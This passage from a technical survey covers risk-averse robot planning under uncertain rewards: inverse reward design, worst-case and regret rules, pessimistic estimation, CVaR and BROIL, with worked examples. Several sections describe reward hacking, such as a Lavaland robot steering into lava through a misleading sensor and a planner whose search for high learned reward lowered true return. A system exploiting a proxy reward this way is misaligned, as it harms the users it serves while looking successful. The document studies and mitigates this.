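θ̂·φ(ξ) − κ√(φ(ξ)ᵀPφ(ξ)).

The second square root is the standard deviation of the path's reward, so the robot subtracts κ standard deviations from the average. With κ = 1, X, Y and Z keep their values of 0, −0.1 and 0.5, but W drops from 0.6 to 0.43, so the robot takes Z.

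The difference grows with the number of uncertain features. For a path that fully touches 16 features whose weights have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, using the one-at-a-time hypotheses subtracts 1, using the ellipsoid subtracts 4, and setting all 16 weights to their low values at once subtracts 16.

The ellipsoid also reflects what the robot has learned about combinations of weights. In the earlier case of a laptop and a table side by side, the standard deviation is 0.77 for a path above one object and 0.63 for a path above both, so the path above both gets the smaller deduction.

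The 2k + 1 hypotheses are less consistent here because they depend on which square root of the matrix is used, and a matrix has more than one. With the symmetric root, the largest deduction for a path above either object alone is 0.72. With the triangular root that many programs use, that deduction is 0.77 for the laptop and 0.58 for the table, although the robot is equally unsure of both. The ellipsoid formula contains only P, so it does not depend on the choice of root.

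A designer still has to choose κ. If the posterior is a normal distribution, the true reward of a given path has an 84% chance of exceeding the ellipsoid's worst case for κ = 1 and a 98% chance for κ = 2. The set is much less likely to contain the whole weight vector. With two uncertain weights, an ellipsoid with κ = 1 contains the true vector 39% of the time, and the diamond formed by the one-at-a-time hypotheses and their averages contains it 27% of the time.

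*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) compares sets of different shapes, including the diamond, the ellipsoid and the box. With 16 features, its guarantee that the set contains the true weights requires the ellipsoid to be four times as wide as the box and the diamond 16 times as wide. At these widths, a path that touches all 16 features equally loses the same amount under each shape, but a path that touches only one loses 16 times as much under the diamond as under the box. So the one-at-a-time hypotheses penalize combinations of features too little if they are only one standard deviation away, and penalize single features very heavily if they are widened enough for this guarantee.

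*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives lower and upper bounds of this form for linear rewards. The LinUCB algorithm maximises the upper bound to explore during learning, whereas a cautious robot in deployment maximises the lower bound.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies the lower bound to comparisons. Its algorithm estimates the weights from people's answers, builds a set of weights around the estimate and rates each policy by its lowest average reward over that set. This penalises features that rarely occurred in the comparisons. Comparisons only reveal differences between options, so the algorithm subtracts a reference vector from the features before taking the minimum.

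### Inverse reward design

Losey and O'Malley adapted their worst-case rule from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the earlier lava example. In that paper, the robot treats the engineer's reward function, called the *proxy reward*, as evidence about what she wants rather than as a definition of it.

Their central assumption is that the engineer tried her proxy on some training map, or at least pictured what the robot would do there, and that she tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour on that map. Let θ̃ be the weights she wrote and φ̄(θ̃) the average features of the robot's paths on the training map when it plans with those weights. The probability that an engineer with true preferences θ writes θ̃ is

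P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(βθ·φ̄(θ̃)).

As with demonstrations, β measures how reliable she is. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) exp(βθ·φ̄(θ̃)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Without Z, a hypothesis would gain probability just by giving a high reward to everything. The division means that a hypothesis gains only if the chosen proxy does better under it than the alternatives would have.

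On a training map without lava, the lava feature is zero on every path, so the lava weight has no effect on the exponential or on Z and keeps its prior distribution. But the robot learns about dirt and grass, since different weights for them would have led to other paths.

Z is hard to compute because each term in it requires the robot to solve a planning problem for a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative proxies, plans once for each and sums over those. They found that it helped to add the hypothesis under consideration to the sample. The second replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over paths:

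Z(θ) = (∫ exp(θ·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This turns the problem into learning from demonstrations. The robot plans with the proxy on the training map, then treats the resulting features as if the engineer had demonstrated them β times. A higher β represents more trust in the engineer.

The robot applies maximin to the sampled weight vectors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two versions, one that finds the worst sample for the whole path and one that finds the worst sample at each step and adds up the results. The second is more cautious because the worst sample can change along the way. For example, path W clips the laptop at one moment and the table at another. Under the five hypotheses, its worst case is 0.6 for the whole path, but 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 when calculated step by step, which is the value for a user who dislikes both.

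The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving each terrain a very bad weight. The whole-path version needs a single sample that is bad for all three, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance, while the step-by-step version can use a different sample for each terrain. The step-by-step version also gives every location a fixed value, so it works with an ordinary planner, whereas the whole-path version needs a special method. However, the step-by-step version can combine preferences that no single user holds. If features are measured as differences from a reference, they can be negative, and the robot may then treat the same weight as high at one step and low at the next.

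Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps with four terrains: dirt, grass, lava and a target. The robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations and planned for the worst case. For each robot, they measured the fraction of runs in which it entered a lava cell.

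In two of the conditions, the robot had a feature for each terrain. One condition tested side effects, with lava the engineer had not anticipated. The other tested reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the reward hacking condition, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed on the training map, so any division of the weights between them explained the proxy equally well. On the test map, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A literal robot could therefore head for the lava if the proxy relied on the second sensor. The cautious robot planned for the least favourable division and went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target.

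In the other two conditions, no feature directly identified lava or any other terrain. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The engineer wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three known terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to sort cells into the three types and gave each type its reward.

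Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward literally. With the linear reward on raw numbers, the pattern was essentially the same as with known features. Some weights that fitted the safe terrains equally well gave lava a low reward, and planning for the worst case meant using those weights.

The classifier made the problem much harder for all the robots. It forces lava into one of the known types, and on a map with many lava cells it has a fair chance of labelling at least one as the target. The cautious robot also did worse because its rewards were linear in the raw numbers, but it learned from behaviour on the classified map. It had to find weights that imitated the classifier and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

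The experiment supports a narrow claim. No human engineers took part, and the program picked proxies at random in the conditions with known features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method by comparing the options under those two conditions, which may make the results there look better than they should. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The method's caution also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

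### Worst cases around a proxy

Inverse reward design needs a prior over rewards and a model of the engineer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace both with one number, r. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations a reference policy encounters, and train a policy to perform as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation.

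They derive this worst case as a formula. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The χ² divergence measures how much the situations that the two policies encounter differ. The improvement in true reward over the reference policy is then at least

rm − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. As with the ellipsoid, the formula subtracts a measure of unfamiliarity from an estimate. With r = 0.8, m = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy reaches the same proxy reward through much less familiar situations, with χ² = 5, the formula gives 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so it may be worse than the reference policy.

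A correlation over the situations that the reference policy encounters does not constrain rewards anywhere else. If the reference policy never encounters lava, the worst-case reward of lava has no lower limit, whereas in Lavaland the prior kept it finite. Liu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that are linear in known features, which shows the designer the worst-case weights. In five simulated environments, both versions had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalises distance from the reference policy. They also had higher and steadier returns across a range of correlations. This second result is more informative, because both versions were optimised for the worst case.

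Large sets of rewards can also contain many that express the same preferences. For example, a designer can add a bonus for entering a room and deduct it on leaving without changing which policy is best. In maximin training, the search for the worst reward can waste effort on such changes. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes them from the search and reaches substantially higher worst-case returns in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds.

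Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested robot planning with a learned reward and no such protection. Their planner samples many action sequences, starting from a policy that imitates demonstrations, and favours those with the highest learned reward. Searching harder reduced the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward model predicted 75% to 97% of people's held-out choices correctly. With a reward learned from human labels, the simulated robot failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, whereas the imitating policy had opened it in 10 out of 10.

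They then limited the search with a χ² penalty whose strength depends on how much the reward model's errors vary across the sampled sequences, and proved that this is optimal for the worst case. They estimated the variation from 100 ranked pairs. The cautious planner was the safest they tested, but on two tasks it kept only 86% to 94% of the return the robot would have earned by following the imitating policy without planning. They also proved that no improvement over that policy can be certified once the errors vary more than the scores.

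### Cautious cost maps for navigation

A ground robot usually plans on a *cost map*, a grid that gives the cost of driving through each cell. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) builds risk aversion into this map. The robot learns from demonstrations instead of a proxy reward and fixes one weight for each terrain before deployment, so it plans with a single reward function. This takes less computation than comparing many reward functions and makes the robot's decisions easier to trace afterwards.

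For three terrains and four possible weights (−2, −1, 0 and 1), the method computes the probability of each of the 64 combinations. It then measures the uncertainty about each terrain's weight by entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all four weights are equally likely. A terrain gets the lowest possible weight if its entropy is at least 1 − ε, and its average weight otherwise. Like the box above, this amounts to taking the worst case for every uncertain terrain at once.

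The test used a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud. The demonstrator drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Ellis and colleagues compared two versions of their method, one with a nearly uniform prior and one with an informed prior, against maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a single estimate. Each ran five times in three scenarios.

| Method | Mud weight | Share of time in mud, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 | Path length, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 |
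|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | −0.687 | 21% / 0% / 0% | 335.8 / 436.0 / 454.6 |
| Informed prior | −1.253 | 6% / 0% / 0% | 343.4 / 431.0 / 492.6 |
| Single estimate | 0 | 31% / 17% / 90% | 327.0 / 267.2 / 465.0 |

The robots with a posterior spent less time in the mud than the baseline in every scenario. In the second scenario, however, their path was more than 60% longer. In the third, the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and took a slightly shorter path than the baseline.

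But these results are weak evidence for worst-case planning, because the rule for uncertain terrain never took effect. Ellis and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so a terrain needed an entropy of 0.99 to get the lowest weight, −2. Mud's entropy was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so both versions used its average weight instead. The four allowed weights average −0.5, so a robot that has learned nothing about mud rates it below zero. The baseline left mud at its starting value of 0, above the −0.304 it had learned for grass. Much of the difference between the methods probably comes from these starting values.

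With ε = 0.05, the rule would have applied in the uniform-prior version and given both mud and grass −2. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud, although the demonstrator had driven past grass and avoided it. Entropy is high both for terrain that people avoid and for terrain they have never seen, because the robot has little experience of driving on either.

In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) use a cautious cost map on a full-size off-road vehicle. They trained a neural network on about four hours of expert driving to predict a probability distribution over costs for each cell, whereas Ellis and colleagues used one weight per terrain. The vehicle takes the average of the highest costs in the distribution as the cell's cost, which is less cautious than taking the single worst value. The wider the distribution, the more this raises the cell's cost.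 The vehicle becomes more cautious when it is going fast and less cautious when it is making little progress.

On a 1.4 km course in snow, the vehicle had no collisions and needed one intervention from the safety operator. Without the caution, the same network had two collisions, both requiring an intervention. Caution reduced the average speed from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second. One of the clearest differences involved traffic cones, which were not in the training data. The cautious vehicle left the trail and drove round them through the grass, while the other planned a path straight through them.

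With so few incidents, chance could explain much of the difference. A third system with a hand-designed cost function had one collision, needed one intervention and was faster than both, at 5.23 metres per second. The cost distributions also mix different kinds of uncertainty. A cell can have a wide distribution because the sensors measured it poorly or because the expert's driving gave little evidence about that kind of ground, and the vehicle responds the same way to both.

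## What a bad outcome is measured against: reward, regret and baselines

Maximin compares a path's reward under one hypothesis with its reward under another. The user's feedback contains no information about how those rewards compare, because it only shows how the user ranks two paths.

Suppose a robot has two reward hypotheses and two options. Option A is worth 4 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, and option B is worth 2 under both. A's lowest reward is 1 and B's is 2, so a robot using maximin chooses B. Adding 10 to every reward under the second hypothesis makes A worth 4 and 11 and B worth 2 and 12, so the robot now chooses A.

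If two reward functions differ only by a constant, the robot cannot learn from comparisons which one is right. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of an answer depends only on the difference between two rewards, and adding 10 to both does not change that difference. Demonstrations and corrections cannot reveal the constant either, because adding it to every option does not change which one is best. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constant can even vary with the context, which for a robot might be the room it is in. This does not affect a risk-neutral robot, because a constant added under one hypothesis raises the average reward of every option equally.

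With linear rewards, a path whose features are all zero is worth zero to every user, so the constant depends on where the engineer puts each feature's zero. In the coffee example, she could score the laptop and table features as 0 if the path crosses the object and −1 if it stays clear. The differences between paths don't change, so the same comparisons give the same posterior. But the detour Z is now worth −0.5 to a user who likes coffee above the laptop. The lowest rewards over the five hypotheses become 0 for X, −0.1 for Y and −0.5 for Z, so maximin sends the coffee over the laptop.

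### Minimax regret

One way to remove the constant is to use regret, which measures each path against the best path for the same user. The *minimax regret* rule, which Leonard Savage described in 1951, takes the path whose largest regret is smallest:

ξ = arg min_ξ max_γ [max_ξ′ γ·φ(ξ′) − γ·φ(ξ)], with γ in Γ.

Adding a constant to the reward under one hypothesis doesn't change regret, because the constant appears in both terms and cancels. In the example with A and B, the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule selects A with or without the extra 10.

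For the three coffee paths, the regrets are as follows.

| Hypothesis | X, over the laptop | Y, over the table | Z, round both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Laptop good | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Laptop bad | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Table good | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Table bad | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Minimax regret selects X, whereas maximin selects Z. Z does badly on regret because regret also counts gains the robot missed. If the user likes coffee above the laptop, X is worth 2 and Z is worth 0.5, so that user loses 1.5 when the robot takes the detour. Maximin does not count this loss because Z's own reward is the same for every user.

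More uncertainty does not make the robot more cautious here under minimax regret. If the standard deviation of the laptop and table weights is s, the largest regrets are s − 0.1 for X, s + 0.1 for Y and s + 0.5 for Z, for any s above 0.1, so the robot takes X whether s is 1 or 10. It would take Z if the designer removed the two hypotheses in which the user likes coffee above an object, because the largest regret of Z would then fall to 0.5. Whether minimax regret produces caution therefore depends on whether the designer thinks a user might like what a cautious robot would avoid. A user seems unlikely to like coffee above a laptop, but a symmetric posterior gives this the same probability as disliking it.

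Another known weakness of the rule is that adding an option the robot never takes can change its choice. Suppose a fourth path crosses the table twice and has the features (0.8, 0, 2). It would be worth 2.8 to a user who likes coffee above the table, which raises the largest regret of X to 1.8. The largest regret of Y stays at 1.1 and that of the new path is 2.2, so the robot switches from X to Y. Under maximin, the robot would still take Z.

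### The scale that regret leaves open

Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis leaves regret unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by a constant scales the regret too. In the earlier example of A and B, tripling all rewards under the second hypothesis makes A worth 3 and B worth 6 there. The largest regret of A rises to 3 while that of B stays at 2, so minimax regret now selects B.

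In the coffee example, doubling the rewards under "laptop bad" and "table bad" raises the largest regret to 1.8 for X and 2.2 for Y. It stays at 1.5 for Z, the detour, so a robot using minimax regret now takes Z. The choice between the boldest and the safest path therefore depends on whether one user dislikes coffee above a laptop more than another user would like it.

The user's answers cannot determine the scale of the reward if their reliability β is also unknown, since a larger scale and a higher β have the same effect on the answers. If the designer fixes β, the robot can infer the scale from how consistent the answers are, but consistency is a doubtful measure of harm. Someone may always choose a path they only slightly prefer, or choose carelessly about something that matters a great deal to them.

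Subtracting a baseline does not remove differences in scale between reward hypotheses either. In their paper on robust imitation learning, Brown and colleagues scale every sampled weight vector to length 1, as Bayesian REX does. They justify this on the grounds that rescaling a reward function does not change its best policy, but the convention still affects comparisons across hypotheses.

### Reference features in inverse reward design

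In a supplement to the Lavaland experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same problem with the zero point. Their way of learning is immune to it. If every feature on the training map shifts by a fixed vector, the numerator and the normalising constant of the posterior change by the same factor, so the posterior does not change. Worst-case planning is not immune. They conclude that "Rewards need a reference point" and subtract the reward of some *reference features* before looking for the worst hypothesis. With reference features c, the rule becomes

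ξ = arg max_ξ min_γ γ·(φ(ξ) − c).

A shift in the features now cancels out, but the choice of c matters a great deal. The next table shows the lowest rewards over the five hypotheses relative to each coffee path in turn.

| Reference | X | Y | Z | Maximin takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −1.1 | −1.5 | X |
| Y | −0.9 | 0 | −1.4 | Y |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | Z |

The robot chooses the reference path every time, because that path scores exactly zero under every hypothesis and another path can beat it only by scoring higher under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about this effect, because an engineer who happened to give one action a feature vector of zeros would make the robot choose that action almost regardless of the evidence.

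The largest shortfall in each column of the table is 0.9 for X, 1.1 for Y and 1.5 for Z, matching the largest regrets found earlier. Minimax regret therefore amounts to testing a path against every possible choice of reference features and keeping the largest shortfall.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three references. The first is the robot's initial state, which makes staying put worth zero under every hypothesis. A robot that is very uncertain about its user's preferences then tends to stay where it is. The original coffee features also make staying put worth zero, because an arm that never moves makes no progress and crosses nothing.

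The second reference is the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training map. When the robot is in doubt, it tries to do something like what the engineer had in mind when she wrote the reward. For example, if all the training trips had gone round both objects, the reference would be the features of Z, and the robot would keep taking the detour.

For the third, they subtract a different number under each hypothesis, the logarithm of the sum (written as an integral) of exp(reward) over all paths. This controls for how much reward is available under that hypothesis. It is also close to using regret, because this logarithm is a smoothed version of the largest reward. With the three coffee paths, the lowest scores are −1.63 for X, −1.76 for Y and −1.94 for Z, so the ranking is the same as under minimax regret.

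They tried all three in an internal comparison before the main experiment, using the two Lavaland conditions in which the robot had a feature for each terrain. The training-map reference did best. They think this is because the maps were similar, since a test map with some lava usually still had a path much like those on the training map. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation. For example, a robot that moves from a lawn to a warehouse may have no familiar path to follow.

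Later work does not always use a reference. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) scores each location by either its lowest reward among the sampled hypotheses or its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. Both scores depend on the features' zero point, because shifting the features adds a different constant to the reward under each hypothesis, which changes both the minimum and the variance.

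### The demonstration as a baseline

If the user has shown the robot how to do the task, the demonstration is a natural reference. Brown and colleagues offer two performance measures in their method, BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning). The *absolute* measure is the policy's reward under a hypothesis. *Baseline regret* is the policy's reward minus the demonstration's reward under the same hypothesis. Despite its name, higher values are better, and a positive value means the robot outperforms the demonstrator.

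An experiment compared the measures in a small grid of red and white cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. The reward for each colour was unknown. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only, which suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. It included no actions for the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out leads through red.

The robot drew 2,000 reward hypotheses from its posterior and chose a policy by its average result over the worst 5% of them. It took a shortcut through a red cell on the far right when using the absolute measure, but avoided red completely when using baseline regret.

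To see why, consider a simplified version in which the shortcut has one red cell and two white ones, while the detour and the demonstration each have five white cells. There are two hypotheses, and later cells count as much as earlier ones.

| Weights | Shortcut | Detour | Shortcut minus demonstration | Detour minus demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White −0.6, red −0.8 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| White 0, red −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
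| Lowest value | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

In absolute terms, the worst case is that white cells also carry a high penalty, and the shortcut limits the total penalty by being short. The baseline measure does not count a high penalty on white cells against the detour, because the demonstration incurred it too. The remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones, which the demonstrator never risked.

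When Brown and colleagues gave more weight to average reward, the robot with the baseline measure became more willing to cross red cells. If only the average counts, the two measures always lead to the same policy, because the demonstration's average reward doesn't depend on the policy.

The experiment evaluated the policies on the posterior and, by design, did not pick a true reward, so it does not show which policy a user would have preferred. The paper notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning favours relative measures when a good baseline exists. A fixed baseline also avoids the weakness of minimax regret, because adding a new path leaves the other paths' scores unchanged.

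The drawback is that the robot copies the demonstrator's mistakes. If a user pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person, as in the example from Merker and colleagues, the mug comes just as close in the baseline. The robot then treats that distance as free of risk and any other distance as risky.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Reference features also appear in a method with a mathematical guarantee. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* starts from the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which the user's answers are most probable. It then records which differences between paths the comparisons covered, in the matrix

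Σ = average of (φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₀))(φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₀))ᵀ over all compared pairs.

With that estimate as θ̂ and a reference vector v, the score of a path is

θ̂·(φ(ξ) − v) − f √((φ(ξ) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(ξ) − v)).

This is the ellipsoid formula from the previous section, with Σ⁻¹ in place of the covariance. The number f sets the size of the ellipsoid and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If the comparisons never vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse, so the algorithm adds a small number to its diagonal.

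The paper shows why the reference vector v is necessary with an example of two actions. Their features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives evidence about only the second weight. Without a reference, both actions incur a huge penalty for the first feature, although it cannot affect the choice. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the penalty is moderate. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

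The reference v still influences which paths count as cautious. Suppose a user has compared coffee paths X and Y many times and has never seen Z. If v is the features of X, the algorithm weighs Y against X and penalises Z heavily because the user has never compared it with anything. If v is the features of Z, Z's score is zero, X and Y are both penalised heavily, and the robot takes Z, the detour. This kind of pessimism favours paths that the data connect to the reference, whether or not those paths keep the coffee away from the laptop.

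The guarantee holds when the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid, which happens with high probability for a suitable f. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the best policy's score because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest score. The best policy's score is at most two penalties below its true value, one for a possible error in the estimate and one that the algorithm subtracts. So the robot loses at most twice the best policy's penalty.

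The coverage condition requires this penalty to be bounded, so the comparisons must cover the difference between the best policy's average features and v, but they don't have to cover the bad policies. Under this condition, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

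A robot that maximises the estimated reward has no such protection, since it may pick a rarely compared option whose estimate is too high by chance. The paper constructs a problem with four actions in which this robot loses at least 0.1 on average however large the number of comparisons, n, while the pessimistic robot's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. In a simulation of that problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each sample size, the pessimistic policy improved, but the reward-maximising policy stayed bad even though the estimated weights converged in the directions that the data covered.

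For robots, the same guarantee holds when users compare whole trajectories and the effects of the robot's actions on its surroundings are known. The guarantee is harder to obtain when users compare single actions, because pessimism then requires a lower bound on the value of every policy, and the data provide one only for the best policy. With demonstrations, the bound also grows with the number of possible trajectories, which is enormous for a robot arm.

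The guarantee is of little use for a robot that has learned from only a few comparisons. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so a designer cannot calculate what it guarantees after ten comparisons. It also gets looser when rewards can be large, because users then answer almost every question the same way each time, which reveals less about the size of the difference in reward. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the main term by about 30.

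### When the plain estimate is enough

Later work confirms the main advantage of pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that with pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy rather than every policy. The drawback, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high, much as the cautious robot in Lavaland would avoid a pot of gold.

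*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pessimism is sometimes unnecessary. The paper studies language models, whose training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by a factor between exp(−h) and exp(h), where a larger h means a weaker penalty. Since the policy cannot put much probability on anything the reference policy rarely does, using the plain estimate without pessimism comes within ε of the best result with a number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε. Earlier work needed pessimism to reach that rate.

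The result assumes that the comparisons cover the reference policy, and it weakens as the penalty is relaxed. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the number required contains the factor 6h·exp(2h + 1), which is about 120 for h = 1 and 1.8 million for h = 5. The experiments used continuing feedback, so they do not test the claim about a fixed set of comparisons, which is closer to a deployed robot's situation. The best policy is also random by design, which few people would want in a robot that delivers their coffee. With h = 1 and a reference policy that picks each coffee path equally often, a robot that uses the mean weights would take X on 40% of trips, Y on 36% and Z on 24%.

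Users can also rate paths with numbers instead of comparing them. The robot can then learn from the ratings or from the differences between them, and Lee and colleagues find that neither is always better. Taking the difference between two ratings from the same situation removes anything that affects both, such as the user's mood that day. But for linear rewards it can make the estimates noisier, depending on how much the features of the rated options differ.

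A designer can improve coverage while the user is still teaching. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a well-designed method for sampling options to compare, which can be computed before training begins, gives near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. In the coffee example, asking the user to compare X with both Y and Z would be enough, since those two questions cover every difference between the three paths.

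## Averaging over the worst cases: conditional value at risk

Unlike maximin and minimax regret, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes into account how probable each reward hypothesis is. For each path, the robot averages the reward over only the part of its posterior, for example 5%, under which that path does worst.

### Value at risk and the tail beyond it

CVaR builds on another measure from finance, *value at risk* (VaR). Let V be the reward of a path, which is uncertain because the robot is uncertain about θ. For a level α between 0 and 1,

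VaR_α(V) = the largest x for which P(V ≥ x) ≥ α.

With α = 0.95, there is at least a 95% chance that the path is worth VaR or more. If V has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average over the remaining 5%:

CVaR_α(V) = E[V | V ≤ VaR_α(V)].

A robot with 100 equally likely reward hypotheses would compute a path's reward under each of them, sort the results and average the lowest five. The hypotheses that produce the lowest five can differ from path to path. For a path that carries coffee over the laptop, they are the ones in which the user most dislikes having coffee there.

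VaR ignores how bad the worst cases are. Suppose the laptop weight has a 2% chance of being −100 and is otherwise 0. Path X, over the laptop, is then worth 1 with probability 0.98 and −99 with probability 0.02. Its VaR is 1, as if the laptop posed no danger, and would still be 1 if the bad weight were −1,000. Its CVaR is −39, because the worst 5% of cases consists of 2% at −99 and 3% at 1. If the bad weight were −1,000, the CVaR would be −399.

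VaR can also make hedging look dangerous. Suppose the laptop and table weights each have an independent 4% chance of being −10 and are otherwise 0. The VaR is 1 for X and 0.9 for Y, the path over the table, because 4% is below the 5% cutoff. A robot that alternates between X and Y has about an 8% chance of offending the user on half of its trips, which is above the cutoff, so its VaR per trip is −4.05. CVaR ranks the options more sensibly, at about −7 for either path alone and −4.2 for alternating. CVaR is a *coherent* risk measure, which means, among other things, that a mixture of two options never scores below the weighted average of their separate scores.

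This property also makes CVaR easier to optimise. Brown and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. CVaR can be maximised efficiently with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_α(V) = max_σ {σ − E[(σ − V)₊] / (1 − α)}.

Here (σ − V)₊ is the amount by which the reward falls short of a threshold σ, or zero if it doesn't. In the example with a laptop weight of −100, σ = 1 gives an average shortfall of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the formula gives 1 − 2/0.05 = −39, the CVaR found above. Any other threshold gives a lower number, such as −58 for σ = 2. The formula also works for a list of sampled hypotheses, even when the 5% boundary falls within one of them.

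CVaR can also be understood as maximin over beliefs instead of over reward hypotheses. At α = 0.95, it is the path's lowest average reward under any redistribution of the posterior's probabilities that multiplies none of them by more than 20. If the limit is 1 instead of 20, CVaR is the ordinary average, and with no limit it is maximin over reward hypotheses.

The limit has no effect when there are only a few hypotheses. At α = 0.95, if the worst hypothesis has a probability of at least 5%, it fills the whole tail and CVaR equals the worst case. With equal weights on the five coffee hypotheses from the maximin example, the robot would therefore still choose the detour Z. When samples are equally likely, CVaR at this level can differ from maximin only if there are more than 20 of them.

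### The coffee paths under a normal posterior

If the posterior is a normal distribution, the average of its lowest 5% lies about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The CVaR of a path is then

θ̂·φ(ξ) − 2.06√(φ(ξ)ᵀPφ(ξ)).

This is the worst case over the ellipsoid with κ = 2.06. VaR has the same form with κ = 1.64.

| Path | Average reward | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
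| X, over the laptop | 1 | 1 | −0.64 | −1.06 |
| Y, over the table | 0.9 | 1 | −0.74 | −1.16 |
| Z, round both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises CVaR takes the detour. It would prefer X to Z only if the laptop weight had a standard deviation below about 0.24. Under maximin with hypotheses one standard deviation from the mean, it would prefer X for standard deviations up to 0.5.

The robot can also mix CVaR with the average reward, using a *risk weight* λ for the average and 1 − λ for CVaR. For a normal posterior, the mixture is the mean minus 2.06(1 − λ) standard deviations. X then scores higher than Z if λ is above about 0.76. At that threshold, CVaR gets about a quarter of the weight, which is enough to offset X's advantage of 0.5 in average reward.

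For a normal posterior, λ and α both control the same quantity. Setting λ = 0.5 with α = 0.95 gives a deduction of 1.03 standard deviations, and so does λ = 0.61 with α = 0.99. λ and α have separate effects only when the posterior has an irregular shape, such as several clusters or a long tail on one side.

### BROIL

Brown and colleagues introduced this mixture for reward uncertainty in BROIL. The robot chooses the policy that maximises

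λE[V] + (1 − λ)CVaR_α(V),

where V is either the policy's reward or its baseline regret relative to a demonstration. With λ = 1 the robot is risk-neutral, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

The method turns this into a *linear programme*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. The method requires the robot's task to have a finite number of states and actions, with known probabilities of each action leading to each state.

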